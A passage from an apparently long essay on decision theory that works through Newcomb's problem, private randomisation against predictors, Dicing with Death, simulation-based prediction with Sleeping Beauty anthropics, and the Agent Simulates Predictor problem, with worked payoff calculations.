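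Bob has to be able to see that Alice hasn't looked. If he merely trusts her, she gains 12.5 cents on average by peeking secretly, because she can show the card when it is Low. If he thinks she has peeked with probability g, then g replaces r in the formula for her loss. At g = 0.1, her average loss is 26.3 cents, and part of it falls on an Alice who didn't look.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) examines this weakness in general. The sender publicly commits to one experiment but can then privately run more and report only the results it likes. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many more experiments the sender can run, and the sender would gain from selective reporting, the sender can't get the full benefit of commitment in any equilibrium.

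*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a sender who chooses which verifiable results to disclose can sometimes leave the audience with the same beliefs as a committed sender would, even when the audience allows for selective reporting. One requirement is that disclosing nothing gets the sender the worst response that the committed policy could have produced, which for a prosecutor is an acquittal.

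### When secrecy hurts

The case for hiding the card depends on the squared loss. Suppose Alice loses the square root of x instead. If she shows Low cards with chance r, Bob's estimate for a hidden card is still 1/(2 − r), and her expected loss is

(2 − r)/2 × 1/√(2 − r) = √(2 − r)/2.

This falls as r rises. More generally, if she loses x^a, her expected loss is (2 − r)^(1 − a)/2, which falls as r rises when a < 1 and increases when a > 1.

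| Alice's loss in dollars | Never shows a Low card | Shows half of them | Shows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| x | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| √x | 0.707 | 0.612 | 0.500 |

With the squared loss, a slight suspicion costs Alice almost nothing. If Bob thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the card is High, she loses a hundredth of a cent. With the square root, she loses 10 cents. She is then like a job applicant whom employers will avoid on the faintest suspicion of theft. Such an applicant wants to prove their innocence whenever they can, even though employers will then infer guilt from their silence on other occasions.

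Alice may therefore regret binding herself to secrecy before learning which loss applies. Under the square-root loss, she would lose 71 cents on average, 21 cents more than if she had shown her Low cards. An updateless Alice who knows the rule shows them, as an updateful one does. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that an updateless agent lets its acts depend on what it learns unless, according to its prior, that dependence would be harmful, for instance because others could exploit it.

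## A predictor that knows the odds but not how the coin fell

A private coin is one more thing that the agent sees and the predictor doesn't. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the agent's chance p of one-boxing and fills the opaque box if p is above one half. A predictor that wants to be right as often as possible would do this, because it amounts to forecasting the likelier act. The agent's expected payoff in dollars is then

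1,000 (1 − p) if p is one half or less,

1,000,000 + 1,000 (1 − p) if p is more than one half.

So the agent should one-box just often enough to get the box filled. At p = 0.51 it averages $1,000,490, and as p falls towards one half the average approaches $1,000,500, compared with $1,000,000 for always one-boxing. There is no best policy, since p can always be a little closer to one half, but at p = 0.5001 the agent averages only ten cents less than the limit.

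The agent gains from tossing a coin only if the predictor can't foresee the result. Otherwise, an agent that tosses a fair coin gets $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half, and always one-boxing is best again. The gain also depends on how the predictor decides whether to fill the box. The predictor that Bell and colleagues study fills it with a probability equal to the agent's chance of one-boxing, so every percentage point of two-boxing costs the agent about $10,000. Against the threshold rule, the coin adds at most half the small prize to the agent's average winnings. That is trivial with Nozick's prizes, but with the prizes of 10 and 5 that Bell and colleagues use, the agent could average nearly 12.5 instead of 10.

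A real predictor would misread p slightly, so the agent should keep p some margin above the predictor's threshold. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best policy is to one-box about 71% of the time, which averages $1,000,277. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best p is about 91%, and the gain over always one-boxing shrinks to $70. At about 12.5 points or more, the agent should always one-box.

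### Keeping to the toss

An agent that follows the coin gives up $1,000 whenever the result is to take one box. A CDT agent takes both boxes however the coin falls, so its p is zero and it gets $1,000.

The ten thousand tickets show what other updateful agents might do. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box on more than half of them. A policy of one-boxing on 5,001 tickets averages $1,000,499.90. If the agent took both boxes on one of those tickets instead, the share it one-boxes on would drop to one half and the box would be empty. Each of the 5,001 tickets is therefore worth the whole million, whereas a single ticket was worth $100 against the averaging predictor. An agent that counts the effect of its policy on the forecast will keep to the policy here, even if it thinks its acts on different tickets are independent.

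The same agent could also get stuck taking both boxes on every ticket. If it expects to take both on all the other tickets, one-boxing on the ticket it holds won't fill the box, so it takes both and ends up with $1,000. Every small change to this policy makes it worse off, so it has to compare whole policies to find a better one.

### Nozick's rule against randomising

Under Nozick's rule in Gardner's column, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomise. The rule covers coin flips and plans such as taking one box if the next object in sight is blue, and it would also cover the tickets.

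Under this rule, an agent that randomises, one-boxing with probability p, gets $1,000 (1 − p) on average. One-boxing 99.9% of the time therefore averages one dollar, far less than the $1,000 from always taking both boxes. This leaves only the two deterministic policies as serious options, and the rule doesn't help anyone choose between them. The usual table of four payoffs then describes the problem completely.

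A predictor can deter randomising even if it rarely detects it. Suppose it detects a randomiser with probability d and leaves the opaque box empty when it does, but otherwise applies the threshold of one half. An agent with p just above one half then averages about $1,000,000 (1 − d) + $500, which is more than the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing only if d is below 1 in 2,000.

### A program that chooses among mixed policies

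In the simulation by Aryal and colleagues, with prizes of 10 and 1, a program chose its own p. The program is "infra-Bayesian", which means that it can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and that it rates each policy by its worst expected payoff across the set. It rated the policy for each value of p on a grid, picked the highest-rated policy, and drew an act at random from it. The predictor read p, but its forecast did not depend on the act drawn.

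The program switched from two boxes to one at an accuracy of 0.55, where every p earns 5.5 on average. Its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as the paper says, it had nothing to learn. It didn't need worst-case reasoning either. The result confirms that a program rating whole policies will one-box when that earns more. It doesn't show that such a program could learn this from experience, which is where the learning programs of Bell and colleagues went wrong.

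The experiment also did not test private randomness. The chance of a full box rises linearly with p, so no mixed policy can beat the better deterministic policy. Against a threshold predictor with the same prizes, the program should have picked the first grid point above one half and earned nearly 10.5.

### Paying to learn a robot's odds

A threshold predictor loses nothing when an agent one-boxes only 51% of the time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a predictor who does have money at stake and must pay to simulate the agent. The paper is motivated by AI agents, because others may be able to inspect an agent's code or run a copy of it without being able to predict its random numbers.

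In their main example, Bob asks Alice for a loan of $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't examine the robot, Bob does best with one that always defects, so she walks out. Now suppose she can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's chance c of cooperating, though not what it will do on the day. If she trusts it, the expected payoffs are

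Alice: 20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100

Bob: 20c + 100(1 − c) = 100 − 80c.

Bob might start with a robot that always cooperates, which earns him 20. If he lowers c to 0.99, he earns 20.8, and Alice won't walk out over a 1% risk when she still expects 18.8 from trusting. So he keeps going. She recovers her fee only if 120c − 100 is at least 2, which requires c to be at least 85%. But once she has looked, the fee is gone whether she trusts the robot or not. She will therefore trust any robot for which 120c − 100 is at least zero, and Bob lowers c to 100/120, or about 83%. (This assumes that Alice trusts when she is indifferent. If she doesn't, Bob sets c a hair higher.)

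At that point trusting is worth nothing to Alice on average, and she has paid $2,000 to look. Bob won't send a robot that cooperates more often, because it earns him less whenever she trusts it, and if he sends one that cooperates less often, she walks out after looking. Looking therefore loses her $2,000 on average. If she were going to trust without looking, Bob would do best to send a robot that always defects. So she walks out without looking, just as she would if she couldn't examine the robot at all.

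Like the agent who one-boxes 50.01% of the time, Bob cooperates just often enough to reach the threshold at which Alice trusts him. But Newcomb's predictor gives up nothing by examining the agent, while Alice will examine Bob only if she expects to gain by it.

### Why partial trust helps

Cooperation can return if Alice has a safer way to deal with Bob. She might register her business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks, which lowers everyone's profit but limits what the robot can steal. Under this partial trust, Alice and Bob each get 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell which kind of trust it has received.

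Partial trust is worth 10c − 25(1 − c) = 35c − 25 to Alice. She prefers full trust when

120c − 100 ≥ 35c − 25,

which requires c to be at least 75/85, or about 88%. Bob now has a reason to stop there. With full trust he earns 29.4 at that rate, but if he lowers c any further Alice switches to partial trust and he earns about 12. Alice expects 5.9 from a robot at this threshold, enough to cover her fee.

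If Bob always sent the 88% robot, Alice could save the fee by not looking, and Bob would then be tempted to send one that always defects. Kovařík and colleagues show that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone, in which both players randomize. With these payoffs, Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice looks in 31% of games and otherwise gives partial trust without looking. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both would get nothing if she walked out.

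The safer option must have a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for the safer option and 20 to 100 for full trust. Lending half the money would halve both the gain and the loss, so it would become worthwhile at the same 83%, and Bob would have no reason to stop at a higher rate.

### When seeing the odds helps

Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds creates equilibria that are better for both players in a broad class of partial-trust games. These are games in which some lower level of trust has the better ratio and Bob values full trust highly enough.

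A similar result holds for games that combine trust with coordination. Alice and Bob must first settle on the same project, and can then trust or cheat each other within it. Learning the odds helps if Alice and Bob favour different projects and Bob does badly enough when Alice walks out. Bob's robot usually goes to the project Alice prefers but sometimes to Bob's favourite, so Alice can learn something useful by looking.

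Letting the robot see Alice's move before acting doesn't help. Bob can then have it defect whenever she gives partial trust and cooperate 83% of the time when she gives full trust. This makes her safer option worthless, so full trust at 83% looks no worse to her than anything else, and she again gains nothing by looking. The theorem covers any finite game in which the robot knows Alice's choice, provided the robot never passes up an outcome better for both of them when it replies.

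Deciding whether the ability to look creates a better equilibrium is NP-hard, so a method that works quickly on every large game is unlikely to exist. The old equilibria also remain. In the partial-trust game, Alice and Bob can still end up with nothing if Bob always sends a defecting robot and Alice always walks out.

### Seeing the move instead of the odds

Alice does much better in the original game if she can pay $2,000 to learn what the robot will actually do. Suppose Bob's robots cooperate 98% of the time. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 120 × 0.98 − 100 = 17.6 if she trusts blindly, and 20 × 0.98 − 2 = 17.6 if she looks first and trusts only when she foresees cooperation. Bob earns 20 by cooperating. Defecting earns him 100 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she looks, so if she trusts blindly one time in five, both choices earn him 20 on average. This is an equilibrium,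 with $17,600 for Alice and $20,000 for Bob.

The robot's private randomness therefore costs Bob $20,000 a game. He would like to prove to Alice that the robot has no random-number generator, because knowing its odds would then be the same as knowing its move.

Alice could also adopt Nozick's rule and walk out on any robot that randomises. Bob would then gain nothing by lowering c to 99%, and the equilibrium with $17,600 and $20,000 would be available again. Neal thought the rule was unmotivated, which may be true in Newcomb's problem, but Alice has a good reason to adopt it. She would find it hard to keep to, though, because walking out on a robot that cooperates 99% of the time costs her an expected $18,800. An updateful Alice therefore trusts such a robot, and Bob knows that she will.

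Players sometimes do better when a predictor can learn only the odds of a move than when it can foresee the move itself. Suppose Bob has to keep his profits in an account with a password. If Alice can foresee the password he will choose, she can empty the account, so he refuses to deal with her. A randomly generated password keeps his money safe if she can learn only the odds. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct a game in which learning the odds makes both players better off but foreseeing the move doesn't.

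### Dicing with Death

Being predictable helps you in Newcomb's problem but kills you in Dicing with Death, a case Arif Ahmed devised in 2014. Death meets you in Damascus and says he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he will wait in that city whatever happens. You die if you go there and live if you go to the other one. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin and send you to whichever city it selects. Death can predict whether you will accept, but not how the coin will fall.

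*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) values your life at $1,000 and sets the cost of the coin toss at $1. If Death is never wrong about your choices, choosing for yourself is worth nothing and the coin is worth $500 before the fee. If he is right with probability R, the coin raises your chance of survival from 1 − R to one half, which is worth $1,000 × (R − 0.5). At R = 0.9, that is $400.

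The coin should be fair. If it sends you to Damascus with chance b and Death knows b, he waits in the more likely city and you survive with chance b or 1 − b, whichever is smaller, so your chance is best when b is 1/2. A fair coin also removes the temptation to disobey the coin after the toss, which Newcomb's agent faces, because Death is equally likely to be in either city and you gain nothing by switching.

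### Why CDT won't pay

Let x be your probability that Death is in Damascus. Since your choice can't move him, CDT gives the options these values in dollars:

go to Aleppo: 1,000x

stay in Damascus: 1,000(1 − x)

buy the toss: 500 − 1 = 499.

At least one of the first two is always 500 or more, so CDT never recommends the coin. Lu, who defends CDT, goes through Ahmed's version of this proof in *On Dicing with Death* and accepts it.

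A randomised trial like the one MacDermott and colleagues describe helps show why. If people were assigned at random to Aleppo, to Damascus or to the merchant, about half of each group would survive, and the merchant's customers would be a dollar poorer. But the people randomly sent to Aleppo have in effect got a coin toss for free. CDT evaluates going to Aleppo as though something outside you had imposed it, so it treats that option as having the unpredictability that the merchant sells. If a trial instead compared buying the toss with choosing for oneself, half the buyers would survive and almost everyone else would die.

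An EDT agent buys the coin, since buyers survive half the time and others hardly ever do. An agent that follows functional decision theory buys it too. Soares and Levinstein suppose that Death makes his forecast by running a copy of your decision procedure. If the procedure led you to Aleppo, it would have led Death there as well, so choosing either city outright is worth nothing, while the toss is worth $499. They admit that nobody has a full theory of what would be true if a procedure gave a different output, but the answer is clear enough in this case.

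### A free coin in the agent's head

It isn't obvious what CDT recommends instead of the coin. The more you lean towards Aleppo, the more likely Death is to be there, and the better Damascus looks. According to a standard account of deliberation, you shift back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts until you are evenly split between the two cities and sure you won't pay the merchant. Something other than reasoning must then break the tie. The philosopher William Harper described such an agent as having reasoned itself into becoming a chance device.

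This gives causal decision theorists their simplest reply. If your own tie-break is as unpredictable as the merchant's coin, you already have what he is selling and would waste a dollar buying it. Lu adds that you could toss the penny instead of handing it over.

Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee the tie-break but not the merchant's coin. Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, works through the alternatives. If a life is worth $1,000 and the fee is $1, the average results are as follows.

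| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Schwarz counts the top two rows in CDT's favour. That seems generous, because the CDT agent gets its free coin there only as a side effect of being unable to decide. If the EDT agent could also leave the choice to a private tie-break, it would do so and average $500 as well.

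The third row is Ahmed's case, and Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision in it. If you are evenly split and Death can foresee how the tie will break, you are certain to die, so going straight to either city looks better than remaining undecided. But if you become sure that you will buy the coin toss, going straight to Aleppo looks better than buying it, because it offers the same even chance without the fee. No state of mind is stable, so Schwarz suggests that CDT might recommend nothing, or might need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. The most natural rule picks the state with the highest expected value, judged from within that state, which is the decision to buy the coin toss.

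To make the instability seem less like a defect, Schwarz raises the fee to the loss of both your arms. Someone sure they would give up their arms would think that going straight to Aleppo offered an even chance of surviving with them intact. But to go there, they have to change their mind at the last minute without Death having foreseen it. Some of the magazine's readers hoped to outwit Newcomb's predictor in the same way. If Death's forecast covers such changes of mind, people who try this will find him in Aleppo.

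### Could Death foresee one and not the other?

Lu mainly objects that nobody has explained how Death could foresee the tie-break if you can't foresee it yourself. Death might extrapolate from your past behaviour, but you have never been in this situation. Death might instead simulate your reasoning, but the simulation would reach the same tie and stop there.

A process can be unpredictable to the agent but predictable to someone else, and Soares and Levinstein call such a process pseudo-random. A computer's shuffling routine looks random to anyone who doesn't know its starting number, but someone who does can compute every card. Similarly, Death could learn where you go from a simulation that included whatever breaks ties in your brain. The merchant's coin is different because the story stipulates that no earlier event determines how it lands. Lu is right that the story needs this background,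 but the story isn't incoherent.

Lu also describes two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties reads your muscles and face as you run up. You have a gadget that can randomise the direction of your kick at the last instant, but using it leaves a small scar. You should use it, and CDT implies this too, because the goalkeeper hasn't made his forecast yet. In the second, he makes his forecast when you step onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then only give you a scar, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

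The second story helps Lu less than it seems to. If this goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary penalties with his eyes shut, then players who use the gadget score half the time and the rest score 1% of the time. A coach who had seen those figures would want players to use the gadget.

Lu compares wanting to buy the coin with wanting to take one box, and attributes both to a hidden belief that a choice can affect the past. But two-boxers can point out that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. No option is always better than the coin, since going to Aleppo is better if Death is in Damascus but worse if he is in Aleppo. The case against the coin depends entirely on your opinion about where Death is, and that opinion changes as you make up your mind.

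The CDT agent's refusal also depends on its choosing a city at the same time as it turns down the coin. Suppose instead that it must accept or refuse the merchant's offer tonight, and will choose a city in the morning if it refuses. Death has foreseen which city it would choose and is waiting there. The CDT agent therefore expects nothing from refusing and $499 from the toss, so it pays the merchant to avoid having to choose in the morning.

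## A predictor that works from an imperfect model of the agent

Soares and Levinstein suppose that Death forecasts your choice by running a copy of your decision procedure. A detailed enough copy would also be deciding whether to go to Aleppo, and it might be unable to tell that it was a copy. Uncertainty about whether it was a copy gave a CDT agent a reason to take one box when the boxes were transparent, and it does so in the standard problem too if the predictor works by simulation.

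### Real or simulated

Aaronson gave an early version of this argument in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). An agent can make its choice in any way it likes. Aaronson imagines one that remembers an irritating summer-camp counsellor and some hidden candy bars, counts the letters in a few words from the memory, gets an odd number and therefore takes one box. A predictor can foresee this only if it can reproduce the memory too, so Aaronson concludes that a reliable predictor must contain a full copy of the agent.

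Neal argues similarly that sorting people into categories could never give an accuracy of, say, 0.9999. Someone's choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or their pencil breaks in the middle of a sum. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and also the room they are sitting in. Perfect simulation of a person is probably impossible, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether the coarser features of a brain would be enough. (A predictor could copy a program on a digital computer exactly, but Neal isn't sure that the right choice for such a program is the right choice for a person.)

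Neal assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. A participant should then think it equally likely that they are real or simulated. If they are real, taking one box costs them $1,000. If they are simulated, it gains the real participant $1,000,000. CDT therefore favours one box by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT favours taking one box if the participant thinks the probability that it is being simulated is greater than 1 in 1,001. At even odds of being simulated, CDT favours one box by $499,500. EDT favours it by nearly $999,000 when the predictor is almost perfect, about twice as much, because an EDT participant treats its choice as evidence of what the other version of itself does, and a CDT participant doesn't.

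The participant, if simulated, also has to care what the real participant gets. Neal doubts that a simulation could coherently not care, since each of us changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to plan anything. This argument seems inadequate, because most people care about who they will be tomorrow but wouldn't give up much for a stranger who happened to share their thoughts.

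If Neal is right, CDT recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates people and two boxes when it sorts them into categories. The strong intuition that one should take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect would then not be evidence for EDT.

### A predictor that simulates half the time

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor that is 75% accurate. One-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. A predictor could get this accuracy by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to simulate the agent. If the coin lands tails, it runs the simulation and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. If the coin lands heads, it fills the opaque box at random.

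The agent's probability of being the simulation now depends on how it handles the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. "Halfers" think her probability of heads when she wakes should still be one half, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" think it should be one third, because on average a third of wakings follow heads.

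In the same way, the agent in front of the boxes faces the choice once if the predictor's coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

| | Halfing | Thirding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the predictor ran a simulation | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of being the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Gain from taking one box, under CDT | $249,250 | $332,667 |

A CDT agent takes one box either way, but the two methods disagree about weaker predictors. Suppose the predictor simulates with chance s and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy R is then s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2R − 1, which is the slope that measured responsiveness in the standard problem. Before anything has happened, one-boxing is worth

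1,000,000 s − 1,000

more than two-boxing, which is positive when s is above 0.001.

Under thirding, there is one real agent and an average of s simulated ones, so the agent is simulated with probability s/(1 + s) and real with probability 1/(1 + s). The gain from taking one box is

(1,000,000 s − 1,000)/(1 + s),

which has the same threshold of 0.001. Under halfing, the agent is simulated with probability s/2, and the gain is

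1,000,000 (s/2) − 1,000 (1 − s/2) = 500,500 s − 1,000.

This is positive only when s is above about 0.002. If s is 0.0015, a halfer takes both boxes and gets $500 less on average than a thirder.

An odder drawback of halfing is that the agent's choice can depend on whether the predictor tosses its coin before or after running a simulation. Suppose the predictor always runs the simulation but, with probability 1 − s, ignores the result and guesses instead. This changes nothing that affects the agent's winnings, but the agent now faces the choice twice in every case, so a halfer puts the probability of being simulated at one half, and its threshold drops to 0.001.

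### How far the result extends

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that CDT with thirding allows the ex ante optimal policy if everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. CDT "allows" a policy here if an agent that expects to follow it would gain nothing by departing from it on one occasion. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors that depend on the policy in more complicated ways.

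In the simplest case, the chance q of a full box is what would result if the predictor ran a fixed number of simulations and applied some rule to their choices. This is possible exactly when q and 1 − q can both be written as polynomials in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. No such rule gives q = 4p(1 − p). The box must be empty at p = 0, where every simulation takes both boxes, so the rule must leave it empty whenever that happens. At p = 1/2, all the simulations will sometimes take both boxes, so the rule will sometimes leave the box empty, even though q = 1 there.

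If q is continuous, simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the real one. If q is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues do not need simulations. Instead, the agent assigns some probability to being the prediction itself, and the probability required depends on how the prediction responds to small changes in the policy. CDT then always allows the ex ante optimal policy.

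It may allow bad policies too, as an example about twins shows. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget and has to choose on two separate wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if Theodora cooperates, plus 2 if she herself defects. If Dorothea cooperates with chance p, Theodora does so on each waking with chance

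1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if, each time she woke, she imagined Dorothea choosing three times and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. A Dorothea who accepts this model should think there is a 6/7 probability that she exists only in her sister's imagination.

CDT then allows three policies. Dorothea can cooperate 88% of the time, which is the best policy and has an average payoff of 2.19. She can always defect, for an average of 2.08. Or she can cooperate 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available and averages 1.68. CDT allows the worst policy because the payoff is flat at its lowest point, so no small change seems worth making. With the 75% predictor, q is a straight line, so CDT allows only one-boxing.

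### Three unreliable simulations

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations of the participant and goes by the majority. Each simulation tosses its own coin if the participant randomises. A participant who takes one box with chance p then finds the opaque box full with chance

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The best p is 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 games. This pays eight cents more on average than always taking one box. A very small chance of two-boxing hardly affects the forecast, because a single simulation that takes both boxes can't change the majority of the three.

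This is another case of the private coin, which becomes more valuable as the number of simulations grows. With 101 simulations, taking the majority is close to applying the sharp threshold at one half that made randomising worthwhile before. The best p is about 70%, and the gain is about $287.

A CDT participant can keep to Neal's policy. There is one real participant for every three simulations, so the participant is real with probability 1/4. If simulated, their choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with chance 2p(1 − p). The gain from taking one box on this occasion is therefore

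(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000,

which is zero at p = 0.99983. If p rises any further, taking both boxes looks better, and if it falls a little, taking one does.

The same formula has a less welcome consequence that Neal doesn't mention. At p = 0 it equals −$250. Participants who are sure that every other version of themselves will take both boxes see no point in being the only simulation to take one, so they take both and end up with $1,000. They would take one box only if they thought each of the others had more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of doing the same. This can't happen with a single simulation, because its choice to take one box is enough to get the box filled.

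### Where no belief about simulations helps

Cooper and colleagues prove that their approach can fail if a small change in the agent's policy can abruptly change the forecast. In their example, someone gives the agent a bottle of wine. A predictor poisoned the wine the day before if there was any chance that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

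But an agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain it 1. If it is the predictor's simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink whether or not the wine is poisoned. So any nonzero probability of being real makes drinking look better. A CDT agent that gives some probability to being real and none to situations that can't arise therefore can't keep to the best policy, whatever else it believes about where it is.

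The approach also fails if the real and simulated agents can't randomise independently. Suppose the agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, or keep its money. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take, or in a random one if the simulation took neither. If the two agents can randomise independently, the agent should pick a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average. If their random choices always match, it should keep its money, because any box it bought would be empty. But an agent that expects to keep its money also expects the $3 to be in a random box, in which case the real agent would gain 50 cents on average by buying one.

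This could easily happen with a pseudo-random coin, which the predictor can copy along with everything else. The agent would then need to know which of its coins the simulation shares.

### Something the simulation left out

A simulation of a person in a room will leave things out. Suppose the agent sees something, such as a fly on the transparent box, that appears in real rooms with chance r and in simulated ones with chance v. If the predictor always simulates, an agent that sees the fly and reasons by thirding is simulated with probability v/(v + r). A CDT agent takes one box if

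1,000,000 v > 1,000 r,

which means that the fly must be at least a thousandth as likely in the simulation as in reality.

So seeing something unlikely is a reason to take both boxes only if the simulation is much less likely to see it than the real agent is. In the example with ten thousand tickets, an agent that was sure it was real took both boxes at ticket 17 because its choice there had so little effect on the forecast. If the predictor instead simulates the agent drawing a random ticket, the simulation is just as likely to draw ticket 17 as the real agent is. The holder of ticket 17 then has an even chance of being simulated, so a CDT agent takes one box.

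If the predictor never simulates flies, v is zero. An agent that sees a fly then knows it is real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. An updateless agent also plans to take the extra $1,000 when there is a fly, because what it would do in that case has no effect on the forecast, just as it took the extra money in a branch that the predictor didn't check. It plans to take one box otherwise. If one real room in ten has a fly, this plan gains it $100 on average.

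If every real room smells of coffee and no simulated room does, an agent that follows the same reasoning gets $1,001,000 every time, because the simulation takes one box and the real agent takes both. Such a predictor would always be wrong and would soon lose its reputation for accuracy. A predictor that knows its simulation can't smell anything might correct for this by working out, from how the agent usually reasons, what the agent would do if it smelled coffee.

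CDT and updateless choice now disagree. The CDT agent smells the coffee, concludes that it is the real agent, and takes both boxes. The predictor has foreseen this, so the agent gets $1,000. An updateless agent sees that the prediction depends on what it would do if it smelled coffee, even though only the real agent ever smells any. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

The missing feature could be consciousness, since Neal allows that a simulation might think as you do without being conscious. You would then know from being conscious that you weren't the simulation, and Neal would take both boxes, as with a predictor that sorts people into categories. So two CDT agents whose choices the same predictor foresees equally well would leave with $1,000,000 or $1,000 depending on their opinions about consciousness. It is strange for the choice to depend on this, since the predictor fills the box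 according to what the simulation chooses, whether or not the simulation feels anything.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by allowing that the agent might be something whose observations differ from its own. They mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each can see from her own shoes that she isn't the other, but their choices are as closely linked as if the shoes matched. Under their method, an agent in this position still gives some probability to being the other twin, or to being a forecast.

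This recovers the ex ante optimal policy, but the result is hard to regard as a belief, because the agent sees that its shoes are red and acts as though they might be blue. The method also doesn't explain how the forecast comes to depend on the policy. The ex ante standard it recovers is EDT's, so an agent following it would one-box even if the predictor read a gene at the agent's birth. A CDT agent that accepted this would have given up most of what made it a CDT agent.

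### Is a coarse model enough?

One of Aaronson's readers doubted that the predictor needs a full copy of you, since it only has to forecast one choice and might need to copy only a small part of your brain. The reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether you accept it. You would then have no reason to think you were a simulation and would do better to take both boxes.

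Aaronson replied that people can base the choice on any memory or feeling they like, so a predictor that can always foresee the choice could foresee everything else too. That is true of a predictor that is never wrong about anybody, but most people won't base their choice on the number of letters in "candy bar". Soares's predictor Omicron, which models only the procedure that someone applies to a simple problem, would predict those people well.

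An updateless agent needs to know how much the chance of a full box would rise if its policy, for the observations it will actually have, were to take one box instead of both. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, taking one box is the better policy if the rise is more than a tenth of a percentage point. A model that leaves out the agent's childhood, its surroundings and nearly all of its thoughts can meet this condition if it includes the step that produces the choice. The agent doesn't need to know whether such a coarse model could be conscious or could pass for the agent.

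The agent can also make itself easier to model. Suppose a coarse model is right 95% of the time about people who decide by a simple rule and no better than a coin toss about people who consult their memories. Someone who takes one box by a simple rule averages $950,000. Aaronson's agent, who counts letters, takes one box half the time and finds the opaque box full half the time, for an average of $500,500, so it would do better to follow the simple rule than to consult its memory of summer camp.

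But a model can be too coarse. If it contains only a gene or a library record, no step in it corresponds to the agent's reasoning, and the dispute between EDT and CDT returns.

### An agent that can work out the forecast

So far the agent hasn't known the forecast when it chose. Now suppose it has a much faster computer than the predictor and a copy of the predictor's program. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it is good at proving general facts about how programs behave. Gary Drescher described this problem, which now goes by the name Agent Simulates Predictor, and Vladimir Slepnev gave a formal version in 2011. An agent that uses its advantage does badly:

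1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns what the forecast was.
2. If the forecast was one box, the opaque box is full, and taking both pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the forecast was two boxes, it is empty, and taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever it learns.
4. The predictor can't follow the agent's long calculation, but it doesn't have to. It can prove from the agent's program that the agent will take both boxes however the calculation comes out.
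5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A slower agent that couldn't run the program might have taken one box and found a million. The fast agent is in much the same position as one facing transparent boxes, except that it learned what was in the box purely by thinking.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two versions of the problem in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

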